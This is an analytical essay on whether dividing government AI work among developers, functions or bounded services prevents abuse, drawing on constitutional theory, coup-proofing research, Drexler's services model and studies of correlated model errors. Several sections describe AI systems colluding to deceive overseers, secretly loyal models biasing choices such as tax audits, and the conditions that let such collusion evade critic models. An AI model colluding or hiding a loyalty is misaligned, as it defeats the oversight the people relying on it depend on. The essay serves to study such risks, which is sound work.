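No government appears to have deliberately assigned different AI developers to different functions, so there is no direct evidence on whether doing so prevents abuse. But governments have long divided power among people. Constitutions give lawmaking, enforcement and judging to different institutions, and many rulers have kept a presidential guard or an armed police force as a rival to the army. This experience supports part of the case for separating AI systems, but it also suggests that separation does little unless the people who control the systems can refuse one another and have a reason to.

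### Why Montesquieu wanted powers kept apart

The French judge Montesquieu gave the doctrine of the separation of powers its best-known form in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He described three sorts of power in every government. One makes laws, another handles war, peace and relations with other states, and the third punishes crimes and settles disputes between citizens. According to Vile's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* (1998), much of this came from John Locke and contemporary English writers.

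Montesquieu worried about one person holding two of these powers. Someone who both makes and enforces laws can write tyrannical ones and enforce them tyrannically. A judge who also makes laws can change the rule to suit the case, and one who also commands the police can act as an oppressor. Montesquieu defined liberty as the right to do whatever the laws permit, but that right gives little protection if the person applying the law can rewrite it.

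This reasoning applies to AI, but it supports a different division from the one between defence, finance and administration. Suppose a social affairs ministry uses one model to draft its benefit rules, decide claims and review appeals. A claimant who thinks the model misread a rule would be appealing to the same model. Using a different developer's model in the army would not help her. Montesquieu's argument supports separating drafting, deciding and appeals within the ministry first.

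### Madison on mixing powers

Forty years later, opponents of the draft US Constitution complained that it mixed the branches of government. James Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (1788), replied that they had misread Montesquieu. The English constitution that Montesquieu admired also mixed them, since the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament was the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu objected only when the same person or body held the whole power of two branches.

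Madison then went through the state constitutions and found none that kept the branches fully apart. Maryland's constitution declared that the branches should be "forever separate" but let the legislature choose the head of the executive. New Jersey's legislature also appointed the governor, who sat on the court of appeals.

An AI rule modelled on this would be fairly loose. The army and the tax office could use the same developer's model to translate letters or book travel. The rule would apply only when one developer's models did most of the essential work in both. Enforcers would therefore have to measure how much of each function a model performs.

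Two days later, in *The Federalist 48*, Madison went further and argued that some mixing is necessary. He wrote that branches with no control over one another do not stay separate, because the strongest gradually takes over the others' work. He called written limits alone "parchment barriers".

Madison's evidence came from two states. Virginia's constitution declared the three powers separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature decided cases that belonged in court and routinely directed the executive. Judges and officials depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs, so they were unlikely to resist. In Pennsylvania, an official review in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had violated the right to jury trial and changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed. Pennsylvania's executive had broken rules too,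 though Madison attributed many of these breaches to the war.

Jefferson added that power was no safer in the hands of 173 legislators than in the hands of one man. Similarly, using AI models from three developers protects nobody if all the models take their instructions from one office.

Madison's argument also counts against isolating AI systems completely. A treasury model needs to read the army's accounts to check them, but it doesn't need to be able to change them. Madison also saw a drawback to dividing power. He thought the members of Pennsylvania's large executive council broke rules more readily because none of them would take the blame alone. A ministry that runs four developers' models through one contractor's platform could similarly struggle to establish who was responsible for a wrong decision.

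### Could an AI supplier act as a check?

*The Federalist 51*, probably written by Madison, argues that the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another or setting their pay. Each branch also needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use them. Madison expected ambition to supply the motive, because officials who want their own office to matter will defend its powers.

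A US federal judge meets these conditions much better than a company with a government contract.

| Condition | Federal judge | AI developer with a government contract |
|---|---|---|
| Independent selection | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | The government that uses the model chooses it |
| Secure pay | The Constitution forbids cutting a judge's salary | The same government pays and can stop paying |
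| Secure tenure | Serves for life, subject to good behaviour | Serves until the contract ends or the government cancels it |
| Means to resist | Can rule an act unlawful | Can refuse a contract term or train a model to refuse certain tasks |
| Motive to resist | Standing of the court and the judge | Reputation and principle, against the wish for further contracts |

Madison accepted one exception to independent selection, for judges. He argued that they need special skills, so they have to be chosen in a way that favours skill, and that once they hold a permanent post they soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. A developer also needs special skills but has no permanent post.

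A government can overcome one supplier's refusal more easily when it has several suppliers. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War ended with the department using other companies that accepted its terms. A president who loses in court cannot switch to different judges in this way.

It is not clear that companies should have a stronger veto. Madison doubted that even an elected president should have an absolute veto over laws, because the president might not be firm enough to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A company's veto raises the same problem, and citizens cannot vote the company out. If AI needs a check on its lawful but dangerous uses, a court or legislature has a better claim to provide it.

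Competing developers have a motive to expose a secret loyalty in a rival's model. But to find one, a company would probably need access to the version the ministry uses, which only the ministry or the rival could grant.

Madison also wanted to divide the legislature, the strongest branch, into two houses with different methods of election and different principles of action. Two houses chosen by the same people in the same way would have been a much weaker safeguard. By the same reasoning, a second model is a poor check on the first if its developer trained it on the same data in the same way.

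He also saw protection in two levels of government that could restrain each other. American states could likewise choose their own AI developers and divide the administrative function by region, though the federal discount agreements encourage them to buy the same models as the federal government.

### Three ministries under one president

A more basic problem with the analogy is that defence, tax and benefits are not separate branches of government. In the United States, the heads of these departments all answer to the president, who can dismiss them. Each department also writes detailed rules, carries them out and hears complaints, so each does some legislative, executive and judicial work, the three functions Montesquieu wanted to separate.

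Destutt de Tracy argued in *A Commentary and Review of Montesquieu's "Spirit of Laws"* that no way of distributing power can protect liberty while one man has too much power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues similarly assume, in their proposals for AI, a government that can distribute power. That condition would not be met in Rozenshtein's scenario, where a president directs every agency through AI.

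Madison wrote that in "subordinate distributions of power", meaning offices below the top, the aim is to arrange them so that each can check another and officials' private interests protect the public. For example, an auditor's career might benefit from finding waste in army purchasing. Computer security engineers call a similar arrangement separation of duties. Using different AI in the army and the treasury would also be a check below the top. It could help catch a dishonest general or a faulty model, but it would not restrain someone who commands both the general and the auditor.

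Even real branches of government may not check one another if one party controls them all. Tyler Cowen asks on Marginal Revolution whether a party that won the presidency and both houses of Congress would have a kind of monopoly on a restricted government AI. According to *The Spirit of Separate Powers in Montesquieu* (2009), Montesquieu admired the English legal arrangements but feared that the "extreme" liberty of the English could undermine them. Legal separation depends on political habits, and a purchasing rule would too.

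### Sword and purse

Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78* (1788) that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse. The courts, he argued, have only their judgment, and they rely on the executive even to enforce it.

Separating control of the army from control of its funding is closer to separating military AI from financial AI. Under the US Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has approved, and Congress cannot fund the army for more than two years at a time. A president who turned the army against Congress would eventually run out of lawful money to pay it.

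But Congress only passes the spending laws, while executive branch staff make the payments. If a president ordered payments that Congress had not approved, some of those staff might refuse. An AI payment system that obeyed the president would remove that obstacle, and the spending law would become one of Madison's parchment barriers. Buying the payment system and the army's AI from different developers would not fix this if both obeyed the president. It would help more if the payment system checked every transfer against the spending law and could be overridden only with approval from someone who answered to Congress.

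Hamilton thought liberty had little to fear from the courts alone but everything to fear from their union with another branch. He warned that dependence on another branch could bring about this union despite a "nominal and apparent separation", and argued that judges therefore need permanent posts. AI could create this kind of dependence without changing any judge's legal position. If judges researched the law with a model that the justice ministry chose and configured, they would still have their salaries and life tenure, but the government would have shaped the advice they receive on cases against it.

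Central banks have some of the same protections. The governors of the US Federal Reserve serve terms of up to 14 years, and the bank pays its expenses from its own income rather than annual funding from Congress. If only the executive could use the best AI, the Federal Reserve might have to set interest rates with weaker forecasts than a government that wants cheap borrowing. Cowen asks in his post what use the bank's staff would be without access to the AI. With a separate model, they could form their own view, which the bank has the authority to act on.

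For this reason, constitutional theory makes a stronger case for separate AI systems in courts, central banks, legislatures and the legislature's auditors than in two ministries under one leader. This argument concerns abuse by people. If the danger is instead a secret loyalty or a shared fault in the model itself, who commands the ministries matters less, and using different developers for the army and the tax office could still be useful.

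### Germany's separation of data

German law does divide the executive itself, through a principle lawyers call *informationelle Gewaltenteilung*, the informational separation of powers. One public office may not freely use information another holds about a citizen. The principle developed from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, which concerned a planned national census.

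The census law required people to answer questions about their household, work, education and housing or risk a fine. It also let municipalities use the answers to correct their registers of residents, and let statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to other federal, state and local authorities. The court upheld the census questions but struck down these provisions for reusing the answers. It still allowed researchers to receive records without names or addresses.

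The judges were concerned that computers now let the state store personal details indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine files from several offices into an almost complete profile of a person. A harmless detail could become revealing when seen alongside others, so the court held that no personal data could be assumed insignificant. It also reasoned that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may stay away from demonstrations or citizens' groups, which harms democracy as well as the individual.

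The court therefore required the law to specify why the state collects personal data and to prevent other uses, including when one authority asks another for administrative help. It allowed looser rules for statistics because nobody can list every future use of a census in advance. In return, statisticians had to keep the answers confidential and anonymize them as soon as possible. The court also thought that reusing the answers for administration would damage the census, because people who did not trust it would answer less truthfully. The law already barred officials from using the information against the person who supplied it, but the court found this protection insufficient.

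The later census law allowed a municipality to receive individual records, without names or addresses, only if state law organisationally separated its statistics office from the rest of its administration, according to *Volkszählung 87 Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, a German account of data protection in the 1987 census.

This is the constitutional example closest to separating AI by function, because it applies between offices of one executive. But it separates data, not suppliers. Under this principle, two ministries could use the same developer's model as long as the model used by each couldn't reach the other's files. Giving them different models but one merged database would come much closer to what the court feared. The court warned in particular against linking census answers with other authorities' records, or introducing a single personal identifier that would make such links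 possible. The US executive order of March 2025 instead assumes that agencies should share their records.

AI also creates a way around rules written for databases. If a tax office fine-tunes a model on its files, the model may retain some of their contents. Lending that model to the benefits office could then pass on tax information without anyone transferring a file, so the rules would have to cover model weights too.

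The German principle protects individuals rather than guarding against coups. The legislature may restrict that protection for an overriding public interest if the law is clear and proportionate.

### What happens when rulers keep rival armies

Rulers who fear a coup often divide their armed forces, a practice called counterbalancing. They keep several rival forces, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia, so that the regular army cannot seize power alone. Forethought's proposal that several developers build a country's military AI has a similar purpose.

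Political scientist Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) combined data on many countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies, and found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed. Her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, reached the same conclusion. It uses a dataset of security forces in 100 countries, according to New Books Network's interview with her. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

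Rival forces could plausibly help against coups in two ways. They may make a coup harder to coordinate, because plotters have to recruit people under different commanders without being discovered. They may also give some soldiers a reason to resist, since a presidential guard could expect to lose its money and status if the army took over. De Bruin found that the incentive to resist mattered more than the difficulty of coordination.

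Counterbalancing can also provoke new coup attempts, because creating a new force causes resentment in the regular military. According to the New Books Network summary, it may also weaken a regime in the long term and affect the likelihood of civil war. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the question of how dictators manage to divide their forces despite a significant risk of military retaliation.

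Suppose, for illustration, that without counterbalancing there would be ten coup attempts and five would succeed. If counterbalancing cut the success rate to 30%, fewer coups would succeed as long as resentment did not raise the number of attempts above sixteen. But there could still be many more failed attempts, which can also kill people.

The statistics are hard to interpret because rulers who fear a coup, often with good reason, are more likely to divide their armies. The success rate also covers only attempted coups. If rival forces deter badly planned plots, the remaining ones will be more dangerous, and the statistics will understate the benefit of dividing the army. If rival forces provoke hasty plots that fail, the statistics will overstate it. Case studies help because researchers can trace what soldiers did and why.

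Dividing an army may also make it worse at fighting. In her 2015 book *The Dictator's Army*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compared North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war in the 1980s. She argued that governments afraid of coups promote officers for loyalty, restrict training and limit communication between units, and that their armies then fight worse than their resources would suggest. But late in the war Iraq relaxed these practices for part of its forces, notably the Republican Guard, and those forces fought much better. The Guard was a counterweight to the regular army, so rival forces can fight well if their government lets them train and communicate.

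### Which lessons depend on soldiers being human?

Counterbalancing protects a ruler from the army, while the separation of powers protects citizens from the ruler. Similarly, a president who buys AI models from four developers is better protected against a disloyal developer but can still misuse all four models. A government's use of several AI suppliers should therefore reassure its leader more than its opponents. Stopping a coup doesn't always protect democracy either. The Strategy Bridge notes that most successful coups in authoritarian regimes replace one authoritarian with another, but some may bring democracy.

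Using several AI developers mainly makes a plot harder to coordinate, since the plotter would have to corrupt several companies' models. But De Bruin found that counterbalancing works mainly because soldiers have their own reasons to resist, and a drone's software has no salary or status to lose. It will carry out an unlawful order unless its developer trained it to refuse or the officer controlling it intervenes. To keep the benefit that De Bruin measured, an army would need to put the different systems under different officers whose careers don't depend on the same commander.

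But the difficulty of coordination might matter more with AI than with soldiers. A colonel can win over another unit's officers in private conversation, while planting a hidden loyalty in a model requires access to its training or its weights. Doing this to models from three companies with good security could be much harder than doing it to a model from one. De Bruin's ranking of the two reasons is based on human forces and may not hold for automated ones.

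Her results also depend on soldiers making different choices. A coup can fail when only some of them resist. Copies of one model that receive the same order and false news will probably respond similarly, so an army that relied on them might resist as a whole or not at all. Using models that judge situations differently would restore some of the variation found among human units.

People who control AI might feel something like the resentment that De Bruin describes. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive's secretly loyal models already run in several ministries. If the government announced that it would bring in rival developers the next year, he would have a reason to act before they arrived. A government could reduce this risk by bringing in several developers early, before any one company's AI controls weapons or payments.

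## Could AI be supplied as many bounded services instead of one general system?

A government could divide its AI work among many systems that each do one limited job. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made the fullest case that AI could develop this way and still become as capable as any single system. He calls the idea Comprehensive AI Services. It describes today's AI products fairly well, but the underlying models less well, because many products now share a few base models.

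### What a service is

In this account, a service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. A translation service takes a sentence in one language, returns it in another, and is then finished. Larger services use smaller ones, so a system that assesses benefit claims might use one service to read scanned documents and another to check addresses. Nobody needs to understand the neural network inside a service as long as engineers control its inputs and outputs.

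Drexler argued against a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that has its own goals and keeps improving itself. Researchers worried that such an agent would try to survive and gain resources, because both help with almost any long-term goal. A system whose job ends when it has translated a sentence gains nothing from either, however intelligent it is. Planning beyond the task would only waste computing power, so training for efficiency should tend to remove it.

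Drexler argues that narrow systems could together handle a job nobody foresaw, because developing new services can itself be a service. Suppose a parliament creates a new benefit for carers. One AI system could help officials describe what they need, others could propose and test designs, and others could monitor the finished product. Together they could supply a system for almost any task. Drexler regards this open-ended capacity to add new abilities as general intelligence, even if no single system has it.

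The finished claims system would not need to modify itself. Developers can train a model in one place and release a fixed version, then use records from all its copies to build and test the next one. Officials could inspect each version before using it.

A single developer could supply all of these services. Drexler sees large advantages in learning centrally from pooled experience, and considers his model compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. Separate services could therefore still share faults introduced by the same developer.

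### Broad knowledge and narrow tasks

A bounded task can still require wide knowledge. A good translator has to know about sport, chemistry, history and why people do things. Drexler cites Google's translation systems, which learned from tens of millions of pairs of sentences. One of them handled 12 language pairs and represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages, but it still only translated text. Its training data, objective and computing limits kept it to that task without anyone having to write a formal definition of translation.

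A separation rule therefore need not keep knowledge of war out of a benefits model, which would be hard anyway because useful areas of knowledge overlap. The data the system may read, the requests it accepts and the changes it can make matter more. The translation example shows that broad knowledge can be safe, but not that it always is. Drexler warns that similar knowledge could be enormously risky in the hands of autonomous corporations that pursue profit without limits.

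The services model describes AI research as increasingly automated, with products that perform tasks for clients, a pattern that could continue up to superhuman ability. It is also a recommendation that developers keep to this pattern deliberately, because bounded parts are easier to test, replace and set against one another. Drexler thinks people will adopt the safer course more readily if it doesn't slow development.

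The recommendation matters because he doesn't expect the pattern to hold by itself. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it. Widespread strong AI services would make that easier, since they could be used to build agents.

### Why AI systems might fail to collude

Using one AI system to check another does little good if they cooperate to deceive the user. Drexler considers this problem for very capable question-answering systems that might have undesirable aims. He assumes that engineers can control what information each system receives, and describes the conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

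| What varies | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | A design that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Get proposals from several competing systems |
| Defectors | It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Systems share histories and aims | They have different histories or opposed aims | Train some to propose and others to find faults |
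| Repetition | Systems deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once, mostly unobserved | Use fixed copies that keep no memory between cases |
| Common knowledge | All of them know that these conditions hold | Each lacks important facts about the others | Give each system only what its task requires |

Suppose a defence ministry asks five systems for a plan to supply a distant base and has five others criticise the plans. A system that hides a flaw for its own purposes needs every critic to stay silent. It cannot promise them a later favour in return, because they will not remember this case in the next one. It also does not know what each critic has learned to look for. Even if each critic independently had an 80% chance of staying silent, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

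Drexler calls collusion fragile because it needs several of these conditions to hold at once and because the designs that prevent it are useful anyway. A ministry would want competing plans because they lead to a better one, and fresh critics to catch honest mistakes, so preventing collusion would take little extra effort.

Very intelligent systems might still cooperate without exchanging a message. Each could work out that the others exist, expect them to reason as it does, and act on a plan they would all reach separately. Drexler replies that systems this intelligent would also realize that some of the others have different knowledge, or the job of exposing collusion, and that deception is risky. This reply is convincing only if the systems differ. Critics copied from the proposer's base model would have good reason to expect one another to think alike.

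He argues from stated conditions and reports no experiment. His argument is also about answering questions, so it is weaker when applied to the use of force. One honest critic can be enough to expose a bad plan, but stopping a coup would take more than one loyal drone. Forethought's rule that several developers should build an army's weapons has the same problem.

Agents that share a base model across the army, the payment network and the tax office would meet several conditions that make collusion easier. They would have a common history, and if they exchanged requests every day and kept records, they would also interact repeatedly. A government worried about collusion would want to use different developers, which would make the agents less similar, and compartments, which would limit what the agents know about one another and how often they communicate. Critics can also fail without colluding,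 by overlooking the same flaw.

### Rival checks and strategic decisions

Collusion matters to Drexler because he relies on AI systems to check one another. Engineers already check designs by comparing rival ones, analysing each in several ways, sending it to independent reviewers and having a team attack it. These practices need independent participants, and he argues that AI services could fill such roles at any level of ability. But some researchers expect highly capable agents to converge on the same knowledge and the same way of making decisions, so that several agents would be no better a check than one.

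Competition might still push governments to hand their most important decisions to one very capable system. Drexler expects this pressure to be strong for fast, tactical decisions and weak for strategic ones. People are too slow to launch a defensive missile in time or to compete in high-speed trading, so AI will take over those tasks. Strategic decisions depend more on quality than on speed, and leaders can take time to plan how their forces should respond quickly. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for very quick strikes.

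He adds that an AI able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead, leaving a person to choose. In an emergency, a leader could quickly pick from a short list. Since leaders would gain little and risk a great deal by giving up the choice, he expects them to keep it.

This seems right about the formal decision but too optimistic about influence. A leader who picks from three options has let the AI rule out all the others. Drexler recognises the related danger that competition could reward advisers for appealing messages instead of sound ones. Many military decisions also fall between his two categories. When US forces used Maven to help choose targets in Iran, each choice may have been tactical, but together they shaped the war.

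### Services built on shared models

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Soon after his report came out, a single large language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023 he had accepted that this weakened his argument that packing many abilities into one system adds needless complexity. He also thought general agents had become easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

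He kept the core of the model, because engineers can turn a general system into a specialised one with further training or written instructions. He also developed the idea of an open agency, an organisation of AI systems with separate roles. Some systems propose plans and others criticise them. People choose among the plans, and further systems carry out limited steps while others check the results. An open agency resembles a well-run department rather than a single brilliant employee. General models can fill all these roles without needing lasting memory or a private channel to one another.

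A later objection is that seemingly unrelated services may all be built on one of the few leading base models and inherit its faults, because adapting an existing model costs far less than training a separate one for every task. Specialised models remain in use mainly because smaller adapted models cost less to run.

Having only a few developers might partly make up for the shared faults, because a few are easier to supervise than thousands. This helps if the main worry is careless or malicious users. It is much less reassuring if the worry is a developer's own leaders, because they would control the systems that everyone else's services are built on.

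In 2025 and 2026, governments were using AI in this mixed form. ChatGPT's jobs on GenAI.mil and Claude's jobs in Maven and at the US health department are services in Drexler's sense, because each is a task done for a client. In the three-ministries example, the services model describes the contractors' products well, but the base model beneath them is a single system.

### Would general systems win anyway?

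In *How Lumpy AI Services?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treats the dispute as a question about how many tasks one system will take on. He calls a service lumpy if it bundles tasks that would be done much less efficiently if split up, and compares lumpy services with large firms. Most scholars now reject Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant companies, because a firm gains from doing work itself only in some circumstances, such as when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or when contracts with outsiders are hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expects similar limits on AI and thinks critics of this view too readily assume that the history of business and software no longer applies.

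The critics he quotes raise serious objections. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that in computer vision and language, a network trained on the whole task has done better than a structure of hand-designed parts. Shah expects services to arrive first and general agents to outperform them later at most tasks. Another critic argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and requiring people to understand how the parts connect could make the combined system uncompetitive.

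Drexler had already answered some of this. His model allows a network to be trained on a whole task, as long as the task has limits. He also argues that when one opaque system performs many functions, the same work is still done but is hidden, so designers can't test the parts. Shah's examples are still evidence against Drexler's model on performance, and the success of general language models has strengthened that evidence. The case for dividing a system now rests more on safety than on efficiency.

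Human review also slows work down. Peter McCluskey, a reviewer also quoted by Overcoming Bias, imagines AI systems looking for a cancer cure while people check each subtask. He thinks this might delay the cure by hours or by months, which could tempt people to use a less supervised agent. Drexler notes in his report that law and ethics already require much of this oversight in medicine, so any system would have to allow for it. Benefits and tax decisions often have legal procedures too, including rights of appeal, which would limit the advantage of a faster agent. Traders and armies at war have stronger reasons to avoid delay.

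A related argument is that tools tend to become agents. Someone who uses an advisory system has to read each suggestion and carry it out, whereas an agent can do the work itself and choose what to look up next, and customers will pay for that. Supporters of the services model reply that independence has drawbacks, and that a specialised system may do better by calling on other specialists than by learning to do everything. They accept that this could change if one system became able to combine many tasks cheaply. The spread of AI agents since 2025 supports the prediction that customers want systems that act, but it doesn't show that each agent needs broad authority. An agent that can only reschedule deliveries, for example, is still a bounded service.

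Hanson suggests that people who fear very large AI firms should remove rules that favour size, including taxes that apply to trade between companies but not within them. He also lists the fixed costs of complying with regulation, which a separation rule could increase. If each supplier had to pass expensive tests for each function, small developers might drop out, leaving a government with fewer suppliers to choose from.

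### Proposing, deciding and authorising

Even a single organisation can split up an AI agent's authority. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) sets out one such design, AAM/5C, for large computer systems. Goujon is a chief technology officer at IBM Consulting France. His book is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it contains targets and arguments but no test results.

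Suppose a claims agent built on a language model concludes that a claimant has moved abroad. It can propose stopping the payments but cannot stop them. A policy engine, a program that applies written rules and always gives the same answer to the same input, then checks whether the rules allow the payments to stop. The rules might require a month's notice. If the engine approves, another component issues a short-lived digital permit for that one act. A checkpoint in front of the payment system verifies the permit and logs the act before letting it through. If any check fails, the payments continue.

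People write the rules, and Goujon divides that job as well. One person drafts a change, and two others must sign it if it gives agents more freedom. Either of those two can tighten a limit immediately without the other. Nobody may audit rules they drafted. When work moves too fast for a separate decision on each act, the policy engine can approve a limited range of acts in advance.

This goes further than an open agency in one respect, because the component that decides is not a language model. Even if every ministry used the same base model to draft proposals, a flaw in that model would not be enough to get a proposal authorised.

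Goujon argues that no component can widen the range of permitted acts on its own, provided that intact components confirm the facts on which the policy engine relies. The design's protection against collusion depends on this condition, because an engine that receives false information will reach the wrong decision. If the claims agent supplied the only evidence that the claimant had moved, it could in effect authorise itself. Goujon therefore wants other components to confirm the decisive facts. He exempts the agent that runs the policy engine from his claim, since someone who corrupted it could defeat the whole scheme. He calls his argument a heuristic and has not proved it formally.

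Goujon's design also excludes real-time defence systems, aircraft controls and nuclear controls, where a delay or an unpredictable answer could be disastrous. It cannot replace the built-in permissions of business software such as SAP, or reach older mainframe programs that have no way to connect to other software. A bank or ministry that depends on such programs would have to adapt them first or leave them outside the scheme.

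Checking each act would not catch every abuse either. Suppose the rules allow a tax agent to audit any return that meets certain conditions, and 10,000 returns do. An agent with a secret loyalty could pick mostly its patron's opponents, and every audit would get a valid permit. Someone would have to study the whole pattern of choices to notice the bias, preferably without relying on the same base model as the agent. If everyone who signs the rules answers to the same president, the president could have the rules rewritten.

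## Do models from different developers fail independently?

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and on several tests the most accurate models have the most errors in common. If one company's model misses a flaw in a claims system, a rival's model may well miss it too. Using models from several developers still lowers the chance that every function fails at once, but by much less than it would if the models failed independently.

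Two systems fail independently if a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more or less likely. If two independent systems each fail on 1% of cases, both fail on 0.01%, because the chances multiply. Software engineers relied on this multiplication decades before anyone proposed buying AI from several companies.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Some engineers instead used two versions and checked for disagreement. On the Airbus A310, the system controlling the wing flaps disconnected if the outputs of its two programs differed too much. Swedish railway signals turned red if their two programs disagreed.

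In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

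Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on only about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so using teams at separate universities had not prevented shared faults. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people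 to make similar mistakes.

The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other problems. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the multiplication predicts, not that it never works.

### The same test with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five AI agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the screening tests. When these programs were run on a million new inputs, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

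Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex was the only system with no failures among its programs that passed screening.

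Combining programs still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 131 on average, and 68% of the groups never failed. But more than half of the average of 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Voting is very effective against a program like that because the other two outvote it, but it cannot correct an error that two of the three share. Some groups still failed on 419 inputs.

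A government that used three developers' models to check one another could expect a similar result. A majority vote would reject an unusual error made by one developer's model, but it would accept an error that came from a misunderstanding the models shared.

### Monoculture and shared mistakes

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed theoretically in 2021 that it can hurt employers, who may collectively hire weaker candidates than if they judged applicants in different ways. Bommasani and others proposed in 2022 that systems with shared components, such as training data or a base model, are more likely to produce the same outcomes, so one person might be rejected everywhere.

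Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for correlated errors in more than 350 language models. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so for each pair of models the researchers counted only the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

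In the larger group of models, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points. In the smaller group, it raised agreement by about 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. More accurate models therefore tended to share errors even when different companies had made them.

A buyer may know little about links between models from different developers. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

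They also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its AI ranked highest. If the rankings were random and unrelated, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the result suggests that a borrower rejected by one bank's model may do little better at a bank with a different supplier.

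However, the firms hired the strongest applicants when each used a recent model from one of the main companies. These models resembled one another more than randomly chosen ones did, but their accuracy more than made up for the overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA that also takes account of how confident a model is in each possible answer:

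CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than two unrelated models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they agree completely. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Scores rose with accuracy, so the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

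Shared mistakes weaken the case for having one model audit another. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones, and the markers favoured models that made mistakes like their own. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. The bias extended to similar models from other families, so using an auditor from a different company would reduce it only if that company's model made different mistakes.

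Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which are a long way from a ministry's daily work.

### What the 2026 studies add

Later tests covered models closer to those governments now buy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together.

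At that error rate and correlation, when one model is wrong, a second is wrong too about 60% of the time, instead of 8%. The researchers express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The votes of three judges with a correlation of 0.56 hold as much information as the votes of 1.4 independent judges. This figure does not measure how often the majority will be right.

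The models from OpenAI and xAI that the Pentagon kept when it dropped Claude may therefore make many of the same mistakes as Claude.

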